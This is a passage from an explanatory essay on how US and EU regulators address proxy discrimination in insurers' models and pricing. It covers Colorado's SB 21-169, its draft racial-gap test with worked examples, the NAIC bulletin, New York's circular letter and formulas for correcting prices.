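A duty to test also answers Birnbaum's objection that NCOIL's definition discourages insurers from checking their models' effects. Testing can reveal improvements that cost the insurer nothing. Suppose two models predict claims equally well, but one charges Black customers $60 more than white customers on average and the other charges them $20 more. An insurer that has never measured these gaps has no reason to prefer the second model.

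Consumer groups pressed for a law of this kind in Colorado. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) objected to prices that varied with credit history, education and occupation, and backed a bill against practices that treat customers differently by race "directly or indirectly". InsuranceNewsNet reported that the average premium for basic auto insurance was $592 a year for drivers with excellent credit and $1,020 for those with poor credit, even with a perfect driving record. This gap is between credit groups, and only a comparison by race could show how much of it falls on Black or Hispanic drivers.

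Even then, a gap does not prove that a model is unfair, as the wiring example showed. A law based on outcomes has to specify how large a gap is acceptable and what to compare it with.

### What SB 21-169 prohibits

Colorado responded with a 2021 statute, SB 21-169. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the Senate first passed the bill by 21 votes to 14 and the House by 41 to 23, and the governor signed it on 6 July. The legislators gave their reasons in the opening section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021). They found that external consumer data varied greatly in accuracy and reliability, and that some models might lack "a sufficient rationale" for use in insurance. They also thought the data and models might make insurance less available and affordable for protected groups, and reduce those groups'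 use of it.

The main provisions are now section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021). The section protects nine traits: race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. Income, which Consumer Reports had also mentioned, is not on the list. The section covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, as well as health insurers' decisions about which treatments to pay for. Its examples of external consumer data include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records.

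The section prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating on any of the nine traits. It also prohibits them, "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", from using external consumer data, directly or in a model, in a way that unfairly discriminates. The quoted words seem to make the second prohibition depend on what rules the insurance commissioner adopts. A customer could argue that the first prohibition covers external data anyway, since the statute's definition of unfair discrimination mentions such data, but then the second prohibition would add nothing.

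Under the definition, unfair discrimination includes any case that meets three conditions:

1. The insurer uses external consumer data, or a model containing them, that correlate with a protected trait.
2. This use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with the trait.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

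Intent is irrelevant. The first condition excludes very little, because most rich sources of consumer data correlate with race or sex to some degree. The second describes disparate impact. Whether an insurer has broken the law will therefore usually depend on the third.

### What "reasonable correlation" requires

Nobody can apply the third condition literally, because a negative outcome is a higher price or a refusal, and neither can exceed a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1. A regulator or court has to decide what to compare the outcome with, and the parking example shows how much that choice matters. Here we treat parking as external data. Group B's members paid $576 on average and group A's paid $474, a gap of $102.

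One way to read the law is to compare the price gap with the gap in expected costs. Group B cost the insurer $640 per customer and group A cost $410, a difference of $230. The price gap of $102 is well below that, so the insurer complies under this reading, even though much of the price gap came from using parking to infer group membership. The statute's reference to losses and costs supports this reading, which is also close to what the American Academy of Actuaries suggested to Colorado.

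The cost reading is lenient towards accurate proxies, but it is still stricter than the traditional standard. In the police ticket example, the insurer met the traditional standard even though one group paid $26 more on average and cost no more to insure. If ticket records counted as external data, the insurer might fail Colorado's test.

A stricter reading would count only the risk that the factor itself explains. Street parking adds $50 to a customer's expected cost, and group B's members are 60 percentage points more likely to park on the street, so parking justifies a gap of 0.6 × $50 = $30. The other $72 comes from inferring group membership, so under this reading the insurer has broken the law. This proxy reading resembles Prince and Schwarcz's definition. It interprets the word "reasonable" to exclude a correlation with losses that exists only because the factor reveals a banned trait.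 The legislators' worry about models without a sufficient rationale also supports it.

| | Price gap | Gap the law would allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reading | $102 | $230 | Lawful |
| Proxy reading | $102 | $30 | Unlawful |

The cost reading fits the words better, since the definition mentions losses but not why a factor predicts them. But the statute does not settle the question, and legislators left the details to the commissioner, who must adopt rules for each type of insurance on how an insurer can show, "to the extent practicable", that it has tested its use of external data. The rules must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a problem and let them use data that the state's Division of Insurance has already assessed and cleared. The commissioner must also consider any effect on insurers' solvency.

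### What the statute leaves out

The statute mostly leaves traditional underwriting alone. It does not ban life insurers from using, or require them to test, medical, family history, occupational, disability or behavioural information about an individual that is directly related to mortality or illness. A broader exemption, not limited to life insurance, protects "traditional underwriting practices" and long-established ways of settling claims. Neither exemption applies when the insurer tests the same information as part of a model that also uses external consumer data.

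A life insurer that adds credit scores to a model of medical data may therefore have to test the whole model, while one that applies machine learning to medical data alone may not have to test anything. But medical data can also reveal race, as the experiment with four vital signs showed. An insurer might also limit what it has to test by keeping medical and external data in separate models.

The statute does not cover title insurance, surety bonds, or most commercial insurance. The only commercial policies it covers are business owners' policies and commercial general liability policies that cost $10,000 a year or less, such as a café's $3,000 business owners' policy.

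Customers also cannot use insurers' filings to sue, because material that the Division obtains or creates under the statute is confidential. Nobody can get it through an open-records request or subpoena, or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit. The commissioner may use it to enforce the law and may publish aggregated or anonymised data. The protection covers documents in the Division's possession or control, so a customer might argue that it does not cover an insurer's own copies. The insurer could then claim legal privilege, as Workday did with its bias tests.

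Insurers have a defensible reason for wanting secrecy, since the filings describe models that competitors would like to copy. But secrecy leaves enforcement almost entirely to the Division, and a researcher who suspects that the Division has overlooked a racial gap cannot check its work.

The statute does not require insurers to ask customers about protected traits, so an insurer that wants to test for racial gaps generally has to estimate its customers' race.

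### Regulation 10-1-1

According to the actuarial consultancy Milliman, the Division has dealt with one type of insurance at a time, starting with life. Its first rule under the statute, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for life insurers on 14 November 2023. An amendment extended the rule to private auto insurers and health plans from 15 October 2025. The rule still does not cover homeowners' insurance, and among life insurance policies, it covers only individual ones.

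The adopted text is a better guide to the regulation than summaries of earlier drafts. The Division narrowed the 2023 version after feedback from the industry and others, and focused it on race, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Adopts Artificial Intelligence Regulation for Life Insurers*. It again dropped some proposed requirements before adopting the 2025 version, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025).

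The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires an insurer that uses external consumer data to have policies and controls to determine whether this use could result in unfair discrimination "with respect to race". The requirement omits the statute's other eight traits. This is understandable for a first rule, since race prompted most of the dispute. But disability is an obvious concern in health insurance, and in the Amazon experiment, gender was easier to infer than race.

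Most of the regulation concerns management. The board or one of its committees must oversee the system, and staff from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science must form a governance group. The insurer has to keep an inventory of its external data and models, monitor the models' performance over time, and review the whole system every year. It must have a complaints procedure that gives people enough information to respond to an adverse decision. For health plans, a medical provider acting for the insurer must take ultimate responsibility when a model informs a decision to refuse or modify a request for treatment.

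Each type of insurance has its own definition of external data. For auto insurers, it includes telematics, so braking data counts as external even though it records how the customer drives. The auto list omits occupation, which the statute's list includes, but neither list is exhaustive. For health plans, the definition excludes an individual's medical records.

The regulation also covers the outside risk scores that make a permitted list hard to enforce. A score built from external data also counts as external data, and the insurer is responsible for what its vendors supply. A vendor that wants to protect its methods can send documents directly to the Division. The insurer must ensure that external data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose, a requirement the Division added in 2025.

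Life insurers have had to file annual compliance reports since December 2024, and auto and health insurers had to file their first by 1 July 2026. An officer must attest that the insurer complies, and an insurer that cannot attest must submit a plan to correct the problem. The report can be no longer than ten pages.

The regulation contains no test and no limit on racial gaps. The 2023 version required life insurers to document the testing they had conducted to detect unfair discrimination. The current version refers instead to "quantitative testing conducted pursuant to requirements established by the Division". The duty to fix unfair discrimination now also refers to what such testing detects, so the duties to document testing and to fix discrimination both depend on requirements the Division has yet to adopt.

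### The 2023 draft test for life insurers

The Division initially proposed to do the testing itself, according to Gen Re's *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance*. It would have collected applicants' names, addresses and underwriting decisions from insurers and estimated race from these. By September 2023 it had decided to make insurers run the test instead. It then released a draft regulation and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

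The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, is the most detailed description so far of how Colorado might enforce the statute. Its test has four stages.

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer uses BIFSG, which estimates race or ethnicity from a person's name and address. It classifies people as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white. BIFSG makes mistakes, which can distort every later stage.
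2. **Look for gaps.** The insurer compares each of the other three groups with white applicants. It may control for five factors, which are policy type, the amount of insurance, age, gender and tobacco use. It runs one regression for approvals and another for the premium per $1,000 of insurance.
3. **Check each gap's size.** Testing stops if the gap is not statistically significant, meaning that the p-value is 0.05 or more. (The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a gap by chance if there were no real difference.) Testing also stops if the approval gap is less than 5 percentage points, or if the premium is less than 5% above the average for all policies.
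4. **Find the responsible variables.** If a gap passes both thresholds, the insurer runs two more regressions. Both include all the external and traditional variables, but only the second includes estimated race. If any external variable's coefficient differs between the two, the draft treats that variable as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must act immediately.

For approvals, the insurer uses logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes:

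log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c₁(Hispanic) + c₂(Black) + c₃(Asian or Pacific Islander)

Here p is the probability of approval, and the x's are the control variables. Each group variable is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The insurer converts the c's into differences in approval rates and compares these with the 5-point threshold.

The approval threshold misses some large relative differences. If an insurer declines 1% of white applicants and 5% of Hispanic applicants, Hispanic applicants are five times as likely to be declined, but testing stops because the gap is only 4 percentage points.

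### A 6-point gap in approvals

Suppose a life insurer in Colorado has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants. It approves 90% of the white applicants and 84% of the Black applicants. The two groups are alike in the five control factors and in every traditional underwriting factor, so the regression also finds a gap of 6 percentage points. The insurer uses one important piece of external data, a credit score.

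| Credit score | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6,400 | 92% | 1,000 | 89% |
| Lower | 1,600 | 82% | 1,000 | 79% |
| All | 8,000 | 90% | 2,000 | 84% |

With this many applicants, the p-value is far below 0.05. The gap is also above 5 points, so the insurer has to go on to the last stage.

In the regression without race, the coefficient for a lower credit score is about −0.95, so a lower score cuts the odds of approval by about 61%. When the insurer adds race, the coefficient becomes about −0.88, a cut of about 59%. Because the coefficient changed, the draft treats the credit score as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer might stop using the score or give it less weight, but it then has to show that the remedy works.

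Credit accounts for only half of the 6-point gap. Black applicants are 30 percentage points more likely to have a lower score, and a lower score reduces the approval rate by 10 points, which produces a gap of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The other 3 points are a gap between applicants with similar credit, perhaps because human underwriters treat borderline cases differently. If the insurer dropped credit scores and changed nothing else, testing would stop because the total gap would fall to about 3 points, but the gap between applicants with similar credit would remain.

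A small insurer with the same approval rates but only 400 white and 100 Black applicants would get a p-value of about 0.09. Testing would stop at once, even though the gap in approval rates would still be 6 percentage points.

The insurer in this example has no chance to show that people with lower credit scores die younger, because every regression in the draft models the insurer's own decisions or prices and none uses data on deaths or claims. The test therefore applies neither the cost reading nor the proxy reading of the statute. It also treats a coefficient shift as proof of discrimination. That is statistically doubtful, because a score's coefficient might not shift at all even if the score caused the entire gap.

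### Actuaries' comments and the life insurers' alternative

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim of preventing unfair discrimination but criticised much of the draft's method. Its most damaging comment concerns the last stage. A regression estimates all its coefficients together, so adding a variable often changes the others. Suppose the insurer in the example also uses records of professional licences, and their coefficient moves from 0.210 to 0.212 when the insurer adds race to the model. The draft sets no minimum change, so the insurer would have to remedy that variable too. Taken literally, the rule could require an insurer that reached the last stage to remedy almost any external variable.

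The Academy raised a similar problem with p-values, which tend to shrink as samples grow. A very large insurer will find tiny gaps statistically significant, though the draft's 5-point and 5% thresholds largely address that. They don't help small insurers, which may have too few applicants from some groups for a reliable result.

The Academy asked why the five controls left out health history. Suppose an insurer declines applicants with serious heart disease, and the disease is more common in one group. The insurer will find a gap at the second stage even if it treats everyone with the same medical history alike. The draft would bring in health data only at the last stage, where the "any difference" rule applies. But if insurers could control for everything at the start, they might explain away the gaps the test is meant to find. A short list of controls makes sense for initial screening,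 provided an insurer with a good explanation can still pass at a later stage.

The Academy also thought the policy types were too broad. Simplified policies that ask few health questions differ in price and expected death rates from policies with full medical underwriting, so an insurer that combined them could find gaps caused by which type of policy people bought. The results from BIFSG could also depend on which census data the insurer used and whether it assigned each person to one group or used probabilities.

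The life insurers' trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers, then presented its own version on 17 June 2024, as Alvarez and colleagues note. It kept much of the same structure, with an initial screening, a search for the variables behind any gap, and a remedy. But it let insurers choose among methods for estimating race, with guidance from the Division. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed this flexibility and suggested that insurers look for variables that contributed "materially" to a discriminatory result. It also asked what remedies there might be besides removing variables.

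The Academy also questioned whether insurers needed to start with a regression. It said someone should check whether Colorado produces enough life insurance applications for a statistically significant result, since life insurance is voluntary and there may be far fewer policies to analyse than in property and auto insurance. In a second letter, written after a public meeting that September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, since they depend on many things outside the model. Dropping premiums could remove half of the Division's test, and testing approval rates alone would miss an insurer that accepted everyone but charged one group more.

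Flexibility also has a drawback, because an insurer that can choose among several reasonable ways of estimating race might choose the one that produces the smallest gap. The Division could prevent this by requiring insurers to commit to a method before they see the results, or to report the results of several methods.

### Annual reports without tests

The Division has not adopted either draft as a rule. In October 2024 it issued Bulletin B-10.004, which excused life insurers from describing quantitative tests in their annual reports. A year later, in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 and told life insurers to expect to include testing in later reports.

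On 10 June 2026 the Division reissued the bulletin again, shortly before the first annual reports from auto and health insurers were due. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers, and it lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing regulation for that type. The Division does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026.

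So more than five years after the governor signed SB 21-169, insurers still don't have to report whether their models produce racial gaps. They must comply with the rest of Regulation 10-1-1, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's use of external data. But an officer can attest that the company has the required policies without knowing how approval rates differ by race.

The delay comes partly from the statute's wording. To write a test, the Division has to decide what "reasonable correlation" means, how to estimate race and how large a gap matters, and each decision could expose insurers to penalties. Before settling all of these questions, it could require insurers to report gaps, without automatically treating a gap as discrimination. The results would show how common large gaps are and how much they depend on the method.

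### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado also has a general law on automated decisions, but it adds little for insurance customers. A 2024 law would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year. Legislators replaced it in May 2026 and removed all three duties, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results.

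The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers insurance, including underwriting, pricing and claims. But it provides that insurers subject to section 10-3-1104.9 "are in compliance" with the new law in the practice of insurance. The exemption does not extend to hiring, so an insurer that screens job applicants with software must follow the same rules as other employers. Insurers outside section 10-3-1104.9 must explain adverse automated decisions where the law applies to them.

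Under the new law, a bank that uses an automated system to refuse a loan will have to describe the system's role within 30 days. The applicant will be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review where commercially reasonable. The law places none of these duties on a life insurer that refuses an application, though Regulation 10-1-1 requires the insurer to have a complaints procedure. The new law lets the insurance commissioner write rules on what insurers must tell consumers. It also preserves existing anti-discrimination law, so an insurer cannot use its exemption as a defence to a discrimination claim.

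Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general was still revising the detailed rules in October. That month, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

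Legislators may have exempted insurers to avoid regulating them twice, but the exemption applies to insurers subject to section 10-3-1104.9 even if the Division never adopts a test.

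## The case for supervising how insurers build and run models

Colorado has not settled on a test for racial gaps, but its governance rule already makes insurers keep track of their models and put someone in charge of them. Most states that have issued guidance on insurers' AI supervise how an insurer chooses, checks and monitors a model, without setting a limit on the results. Supporters think this is the better approach even where a test is possible.

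### What an examiner can find in the files

One argument is that no single test suits every kind of insurance. Colorado's draft compared approval rates and premiums, but a model that flags suspicious claims produces neither. A regulator can instead make each insurer choose tests that fit its business, write down its reasons and defend them to an examiner.

Models also change between tests. If an insurer checks a vendor's risk score every January and the vendor rebuilds it in March, customers pay prices based on an unchecked score for ten months. According to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that a vendor's update can alter a system's behaviour even if the insurer changes nothing. He suggests that insurers decide in advance which changes will trigger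 a new review.

The best argument for process rules is that an examiner can learn things from an insurer's files that can't be learned from its prices. Under the two models described earlier, which predicted claims equally well, Black customers paid $60 more on average with one and $20 more with the other. If the average premium is $1,500 and a state allows gaps of up to 5%, or $75, both models pass. But if the files show that the insurer compared the two and chose the one with the $60 gap, an examiner can ask why. The files may also help with small insurers, whose results are often too uncertain for a statistical test, because an examiner can read a hundred declined applications one by one.

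Supervising how insurers build and run models only works if examiners look beyond the written policy. Imsirovic warned that two companies can have the same policy and very different practices. He suggested that examiners ask for a case in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process, and ask what the company did when monitoring found a problem. He considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence of control if it never leads to any change.

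### The NAIC's model bulletin

The main US example is a model bulletin that the NAIC (2023) adopted on 4 December 2023 for state insurance departments to issue under their own names. Kathleen Birrane, Maryland's commissioner at the time, called it "an interpretive bulletin", meaning that it sets out how regulators read existing laws. It is not a model law or a regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). By April 2025, 24 states had adopted it and another four had related rules or guidance, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

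Under the bulletin, every insurer should have a written programme for any AI system that makes or supports regulated decisions, from marketing and underwriting to pricing and claims. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. The programme should cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement, and the insurer should keep:

- an inventory and description of its predictive models, with detailed records of how it developed and uses them
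- records of where its data came from, how good they are, and how it analysed and reduced bias in them
- the results of validation, including checks for model drift, which is the loss of accuracy as conditions change
- procedures for telling customers that it uses AI and giving them suitable information about it.

Insurers set the strictness of these controls according to their own assessment of the risk to consumers. That assessment should consider how important the decision is, how much harm a mistake could do, how much people are involved in making it, how easily the insurer can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The bulletin prescribes no particular practice, so an insurer can also show in other ways that it complies with the law.

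It makes sense to spend more effort on a model that declines life insurance applicants than on one that sorts emails. But the bulletin measures harm by the economic impact on a single consumer, which could make widespread small overcharges look unimportant. Overcharging 500,000 drivers by $60 a year each, for example, would cost them $30 million a year in total.

The bulletin is weaker on bias. Departments only "encourage" insurers to test for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination. The bulletin also says insurers should consider documenting the methods they use to detect unfair discrimination, but it names no method and no protected trait. Three days before adopting the bulletin, regulators were still arguing about whether the word "bias" belonged in it. The final version uses the word but does not include it among the ten terms it defines.

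The bulletin has a more serious limitation. Insurers are supposed to reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes", which it defines as decisions that harm a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. The prices in the parking example would probably not count, because they match average costs and so meet the traditional standard, even though they partly charge for group membership. An insurer could follow the bulletin perfectly and keep charging them. The bulletin also endorses the NAIC's 2020 principles, but these don't define proxy discrimination.

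### Outside vendors

Outside firms build many of insurers' models, so a supervisor who saw only insurers' own work would miss a great deal. The bulletin makes the insurer responsible for vendors' data and models. The insurer should investigate a vendor before using either, and check that decisions based on them will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself.

The insurer's contract should also, "where appropriate and available", let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. An examiner can ask to see the contract, any audits and the vendor's test results. The word "available" is a weakness because a small insurer has little power to make a large data company open its model to inspection. Imsirovic told regulators that rights to test a product or to be told about important updates can be hard to obtain. Many insurers may also depend on the same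 vendor, so one flawed score could affect customers across the market while each insurer sees only its own part of the problem.

A regulator could deal with this by supervising vendors directly. In December 2025 an NAIC working group published a risk-based framework for regulating suppliers of data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). One review of a widely used score could replace dozens of separate reviews by insurers with less access to it. But approving a score would not establish that every use of it was fair, because the same credit score could add $20 to one insurer's premiums and $500 to another's.

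### The NAIC's examination tool

The bulletin describes the kinds of documents a regulator may request. The NAIC has since been turning that description into a standard set of questions, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Regulators can use it on its own or when they examine an insurer's finances or treatment of customers.

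The draft has several exhibits. According to Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI, and Exhibit B assesses the risks in how it governs that use. Regulators want to know each system's purpose, what data it was trained on, how the insurer validated and monitored it, and how it has changed over time. PYMNTS reports that they also want to know whether the insurer can audit and explain a result.

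Twelve states began piloting the tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their officials met nearly every week. Some states added the tool's questions to examinations they had already planned, others sent them as a separate questionnaire, and each could change or add questions. Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had criticised the project heavily before it began. Ten insurers were still due to take part.

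According to the NAIC, feedback by July included requests for clearer questions in Exhibit A and a tighter definition of which systems are important enough to report. The definition matters because an examiner is unlikely to ask about a model the insurer never listed. The pilot was due to run through September, followed by two rounds of public comment. The NAIC aimed to adopt the final version at its fall meeting.

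In September the NAIC also broadened the pilot to cover machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Machine learning matters more than chatbots for proxy discrimination because methods such as XGBoost can set prices. Older methods matter too, since an insurer can charge for group membership even with a simple rating table. The working group heard from actuarial organisations about generalised linear models (GLMs) in July. If the supplement left GLMs out, an insurer could avoid its questions by using a GLM to charge customers just as much for group membership.

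### New York's circular letter

New York has asked much more of insurers than the NAIC has. Bailey (2024) reported in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* that the state's Department of Financial Services had proposed that insurers test models and variables for fairness before using them. The department issued the final version, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. It covers external consumer data and AI systems in underwriting and pricing.

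Under the letter, an insurer should be able to show that its external data are actuarially valid and do not serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that results in unlawful discrimination. It should then assess its underwriting or pricing in three steps:

1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class, or on customers who are otherwise similar. If it doesn't, the assessment can end.
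2. If it does, look for a "legitimate, lawful, and fair" explanation. If there is none, change the data or model.
3. If there is one, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet the insurer's business needs, and document the search. If the insurer finds one, it should switch.

These steps resemble disparate impact law, except that the insurer has to look for the alternative. In a lawsuit, the customer usually has to propose it, with little access to the insurer's data. In the parking example, the search might lead the insurer to mileage data, which could remove the proxy effect and make its predictions more accurate. Without this requirement, an insurer satisfied with its existing prices might never look.

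The letter suggests several statistical measures. The Colorado example, in which a life insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, shows how differently two of them can present the same facts. The adverse impact ratio compares approval rates:

84% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.93

The denial odds ratio compares the odds of being declined:

(16 ÷ 84) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.71

The second figure means that Black applicants' odds of being declined are 71% higher, even though a ratio of 0.93 seems close to equality. US employment regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and this insurer's ratio is well above that.

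For prices, the insurer can use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average prices divided by the standard deviation of prices within a group. In the parking example, the gap was $102 and the standard deviation within each group was $68, so the standardised difference was 1.5. Other suggestions include tests of statistical significance, estimates of how a small change in one variable affects the chance of a bad outcome, and a search for the variables that drive the gap. In the life insurance example, that search would show that credit scores accounted for half the gap.

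The department encourages insurers to use more than one measure, which makes it harder to choose only the most flattering, but it sets no cut-off for any of them. The second step is also open to dispute, because an insurer will argue that predicting claims is explanation enough. The department can cite the word "fair" to disagree if the prediction depends on inferring a protected trait, but the letter does not specify how much of a price may come from such an inference.

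### Connecticut's proposal for continuing tests

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is the state's version of the NAIC bulletin. The department added a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, for insurers organised under Connecticut law. A company uses the form to state that it has reviewed the bulletin, and it can also declare that it uses no AI systems the bulletin covers. Out-of-state insurers that sell in Connecticut don't have to complete the form.

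Connecticut now proposes to go further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers would have to keep testing their AI and be able to halt any unauthorised actions it takes. Continued testing could catch the risk score that changes in March. The power to halt a system matters most for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves, such as approving a claim and paying it. Agents are still rare in insurance, where Imsirovic sees mostly early pilots and low-stakes uses.

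How the proposal would affect proxies depends on what insurers have to test for. An insurer can test a model every day for accuracy, security and drift without comparing its prices by race. In July, Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, explained how the ambiguity of "testing" leaves insurers "frozen", according to the notes to Zinnia's interview with him, *Break Some Dishes* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

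The European Union has put process rules into binding law for some kinds of insurance. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life or health insurance, but not in auto or home insurance.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before using such a system, an insurer must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where they need it to detect and correct bias. US insurers mostly don't collect data on customers' race, which makes bias harder to detect there.

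The Act differs most from the NAIC's bulletin in how regulators can enforce it. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules for high-risk systems. They can therefore punish a failure to examine the data without first proving that the model's prices were unlawful. But like the American rules, the Act does not limit how much prices may differ between groups.

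The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, European insurers still have about a year to prepare.

### How much disparity is too much

The NAIC's bulletin, New York's letter and the EU's Act all leave open how large a racial gap in premiums is acceptable. Suppose two auto insurers keep equally good records. Each measures its gap, discusses it in committee and concludes that the model's accuracy justifies it. One gap is 2% and the other is 12%. Neither the bulletin nor the Act sets a threshold that would distinguish the two insurers. Under New York's letter, whether each gap is acceptable depends on the insurer's explanation and on whether it can find a better model.

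Good records don't guarantee good oversight, either. Imsirovic told regulators that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is "in the loop". He had seen little documentation, and most of what he knew came from conversations. Yet many life insurers' models make the decision automatically. Human review would also do little about proxies, because a reviewer checking one application at a time can't see that a group is paying $72 extra on average.

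A 2025 Mondaq article found no significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. This is partly because an interpretive bulletin creates no new offence. To fine an insurer, a regulator would have to show that the insurer had broken an older law, such as the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates, and an accurate proxy can satisfy that traditional standard.

Regulators can reply that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the rules, which the NAIC says is to make insurers aware of what departments expect and which documents they may have to produce. Existing law applies whatever method an insurer uses, and departments keep all their powers to investigate and punish. They can hire outside specialists if their staff cannot assess a model. Officials in the pilot states are still learning how insurers use AI, and it is reasonable to find out what the models do before setting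 a limit that might be wrong. With federal officials pressing states to hold back on AI rules, guidance based on existing law may also be easier to defend than a new statute.

This is a good defence of process rules as a first stage. Colorado's draft showed how hard it is to write a good numerical test, and the records insurers now have to keep would help a regulator write a better one. But the defence is weaker if no numerical test follows, because examiners would then collect evidence about racial gaps without any agreed way to judge it.

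Fines are also an incomplete measure of whether supervision works. An examiner may persuade an insurer to drop a variable without the public learning of it, because examination files are usually confidential. The states in the pilot could make their influence easier to judge by publishing, without naming companies, how many insurers measured racial gaps, how large the gaps were and how many models changed as a result.

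## The case for correcting the price itself

None of the rules so far specifies what an insurer should charge once it knows that its prices depend partly on inferring a protected trait. Some economists and actuaries have proposed a formula for this. The insurer includes the trait when it builds the model, so that the model can separate the trait's effect from the effects of permitted facts. It then removes the trait's influence before setting prices.

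Supporters think leaving the trait out from the start doesn't work, and California's ban on using gender to price auto insurance gives them some evidence. *Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) compared states over time and found that the gap between men's and women's premiums fell by 6 percentage points after the ban. But the study also used machine learning to identify other factors that predict gender, and concluded that insurers' pricing algorithms had started using data the insurers already had as a proxy for gender.

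### Averaging over the trait

The simplest version of the correction uses a regression. In the parking example, a regression that includes group membership would find

cost = $400 + $50 × (street parking) + $200 × (group B)

where each variable is 1 if the description fits the customer and 0 if it doesn't. If the insurer drops group membership, the regression attributes part of the $200 to parking:

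cost = $440 + $170 × (street parking)

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to eliminate this proxy effect. The insurer keeps the first regression but gives every customer the average value of the trait, which is 0.5 here because half of the customers belong to group B:

price = $400 + $50 × (street parking) + $200 × 0.5 = $500 + $50 × (street parking)

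One of the five remedies that Prince and Schwarcz listed works in the same way.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, gave a formula that works with any statistical model:

h(x) = Σ m(x, d) × P*(d), summed over the possible values of d

Here m(x, d) is the best-estimate price, as before, and P*(d) is the weight on each value of the trait. The unaware price has almost the same formula, but its weights, P(d | x), depend on the customer's permitted facts. The weights P* are the same for everyone, so where a customer parks no longer affects the price by suggesting which group they belong to. With equal weights, the corrected prices are

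h(0) = 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $600 = $500

h(1) = 0.5 × $450 + 0.5 × $650 = $550

The table compares these with the other ways of pricing the same customers. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a customer's price and their best-estimate price.

| | Off the street | On the street | Group A's average | Group B's average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price | $400 or $600 | $450 or $650 | $410 | $640 | $0 |
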